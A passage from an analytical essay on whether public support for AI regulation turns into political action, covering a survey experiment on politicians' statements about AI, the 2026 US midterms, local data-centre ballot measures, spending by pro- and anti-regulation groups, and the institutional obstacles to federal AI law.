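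Still, 66 percent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

Most respondents read one of three statements by an invented politician before answering the question about intervention. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both promotion and protection. The statements contained arguments and promises rather than facts about AI. The 64 percent figure comes from a control group that read no statement.

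Everyone could then choose one of three matching petitions on Change.org, or none. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | 4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 | No clear effect |

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is closest to what campaigners for regulation would say, had no clear effect on willingness to sign and raised demand for intervention the most.

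About 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did, or one in 14 of those who said they would. The rest weren't necessarily insincere. The polling company wouldn't let the researchers show the link straight after the question, so it appeared only on the last screen, when many people probably just wanted to finish. But Battiston and colleagues overestimate when they scale the 3 percent up to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, because someone would have to invite every American adult personally to get that many.

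### Why AI had not polarised voters

Of the people who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had not yet made AI a major issue. Parties look for issues that divide voters sharply, but most voters were worried about AI and held moderate views. Parties also couldn't tell which voters to court, because nobody knew who would win or lose from AI.

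A politician would also have found it hard to know which law to propose. Support for stronger regulation rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so people who want politicians to do something about AI may have no particular rule in mind.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining effect on policy views. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5 points, so they could have missed a small lasting effect. But one statement from an unknown politician is unlikely to have much lasting influence.

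The experiment is a limited guide to frontier regulation because it was mostly about jobs and took place before the 2026 campaign, when candidates for Congress began to take sides on AI.

### Did AI decide votes in the 2026 midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger over AI data centres. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned against data centres and beat Republican incumbents (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But the same article also describes a strong national swing that carried Democrats to victory in places they had long considered out of reach. With that swing, many of these candidates might have won whatever they said about data centres.

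AI came last, at 1 percent, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their votes, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, reports an exit poll in which AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both results can be right, because Cygnal apparently counted only the main reason for a vote, while a voter can have several major factors. Similarly, people can call AI regulation urgent without basing their vote on it. According to Balara, 77 percent of voters in the May Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

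Suppose AI decided the votes of 1 percent of the electorate, and 80 percent of those people chose the candidate who favoured regulation. That candidate's lead would grow by only

0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points,

which would change the result only in a very close race. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

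### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without abandoning their party. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed.

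These voters gave something up, since more people in CBS News polling earlier in the year thought a data centre would be good for local tax revenue than thought it would be bad. The votes were also partly about AI itself, because people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to a data centre nearby.

Even so, the results are weak evidence that people would pay for frontier regulation. A town that keeps out a data centre avoids strain on its own water and electricity, and its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere. They are more like people who reject a local landfill site than people who pay for a collective good.

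### Can money buy looser rules?

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future, a political network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least 54 million dollars to support light federal regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Public First, a campaign group unrelated to the polling company of the same name, spent more than 63 million dollars on candidates who favour stricter rules. Its funders include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei.

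The success rates of their candidates are weak evidence of what voters want. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. Both groups also stayed out of most general election races, according to Miller and colleagues.

The clearest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars to defeat him, even though Public First had spent 15 million dollars to help him. Candidates lose primaries for many reasons, but the result at least shows that writing a popular kind of law doesn't guarantee that a politician will win.

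The victory mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of 25 million dollars after OpenAI employees protested, NDTV Profit reports. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor after supporting state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. By late October, AI industry groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

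Politicians can therefore respond to opinion on AI even if the issue decides few votes. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Alex Jacquez of the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. He has an interest in persuading them of this, but Donalds's behaviour is consistent with his prediction.

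### Why popular rules don't become law

In the United States, opponents of an AI bill have several chances to stop it. The bill has to pass the House and get 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. The president can then veto it, and President Trump opposes slowing AI down. A House majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the Senate's consent, but it can't require AI testing on its own.

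States have moved faster than Washington. New York, Colorado and California have all passed AI laws, and Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of the Colorado and California laws, won House seats in November. Majorities in both parties want AI rules, so Washington's slower pace probably has more to do with who can block a bill than with what voters think.

European governments have also acted against the public's apparent wishes, or not acted at all. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, although majorities in all seven countries YouGov surveyed the previous autumn preferred effective regulation to faster development. These requirements mainly concern uses such as recruitment and lending, not frontier models, and people are less likely to notice a postponement than a repeal. The United Kingdom still has no frontier AI bill, although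 British respondents had the strongest preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment.

Public opinion may still have had some effect in these cases, since governments might have regulated even less if the public had been indifferent. But a government can evidently disappoint a large majority on AI with few political consequences.

### Broad but shallow?

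Most of this evidence fits the view that most people favour AI regulation but few act on that preference. Some supporters of stricter rules, who have an interest in saying so, reply that the issue is only starting to matter. Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One says we are seeing the beginning of AI "driving election cycles", and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar calls the 2026 results an early tremor.

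AI in general may be becoming an important political issue. In March 2026, Battiston and colleagues wrote that parties had not made it an important part of their platforms, but by November candidates for the Senate and for governor had built campaigns around data centres. Much of this new attention goes to electricity bills, water, jobs and the power of billionaires. Pre-release testing of frontier models has not received comparable attention, and support for it is probably still shallow.

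Shallow support should be easier for a campaign to change. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a politician's optimistic statement about AI reduced demand for intervention by less than 3 points, and a balanced statement, which included arguments from both sides, raised it. In Gallego and Kuo's study, however, arguments about the costs of regulation lowered support in most areas. The results probably differ because the optimistic politician praised AI without attacking any rule, and the balanced one promised both growth and protection, so respondents didn't have to choose between them. Opponents of a real bill would talk about its costs, as the arguments in Gallego and Kuo's study did.

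Party leaders could affect public support more than either side's arguments do. Battiston and colleagues' experiment used an invented politician, so it couldn't test how respondents react to a leader they already follow. So far the two parties' voters hold similar views. In the May Fox News poll, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. If Democrats keep campaigning against technology billionaires while a Republican president opposes restrictions, Republican voters may start to see AI rules as the other party's cause, much as Conservative voters did with Canada's carbon tax.

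Industry money may slow this down, because Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties. Some Republicans also want rules of their own. Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Republican votes matter because a party with fewer than 60 senators can't pass a law alone. If Democrats make AI regulation a partisan issue, they could therefore gain seats but find it harder to pass a federal law.
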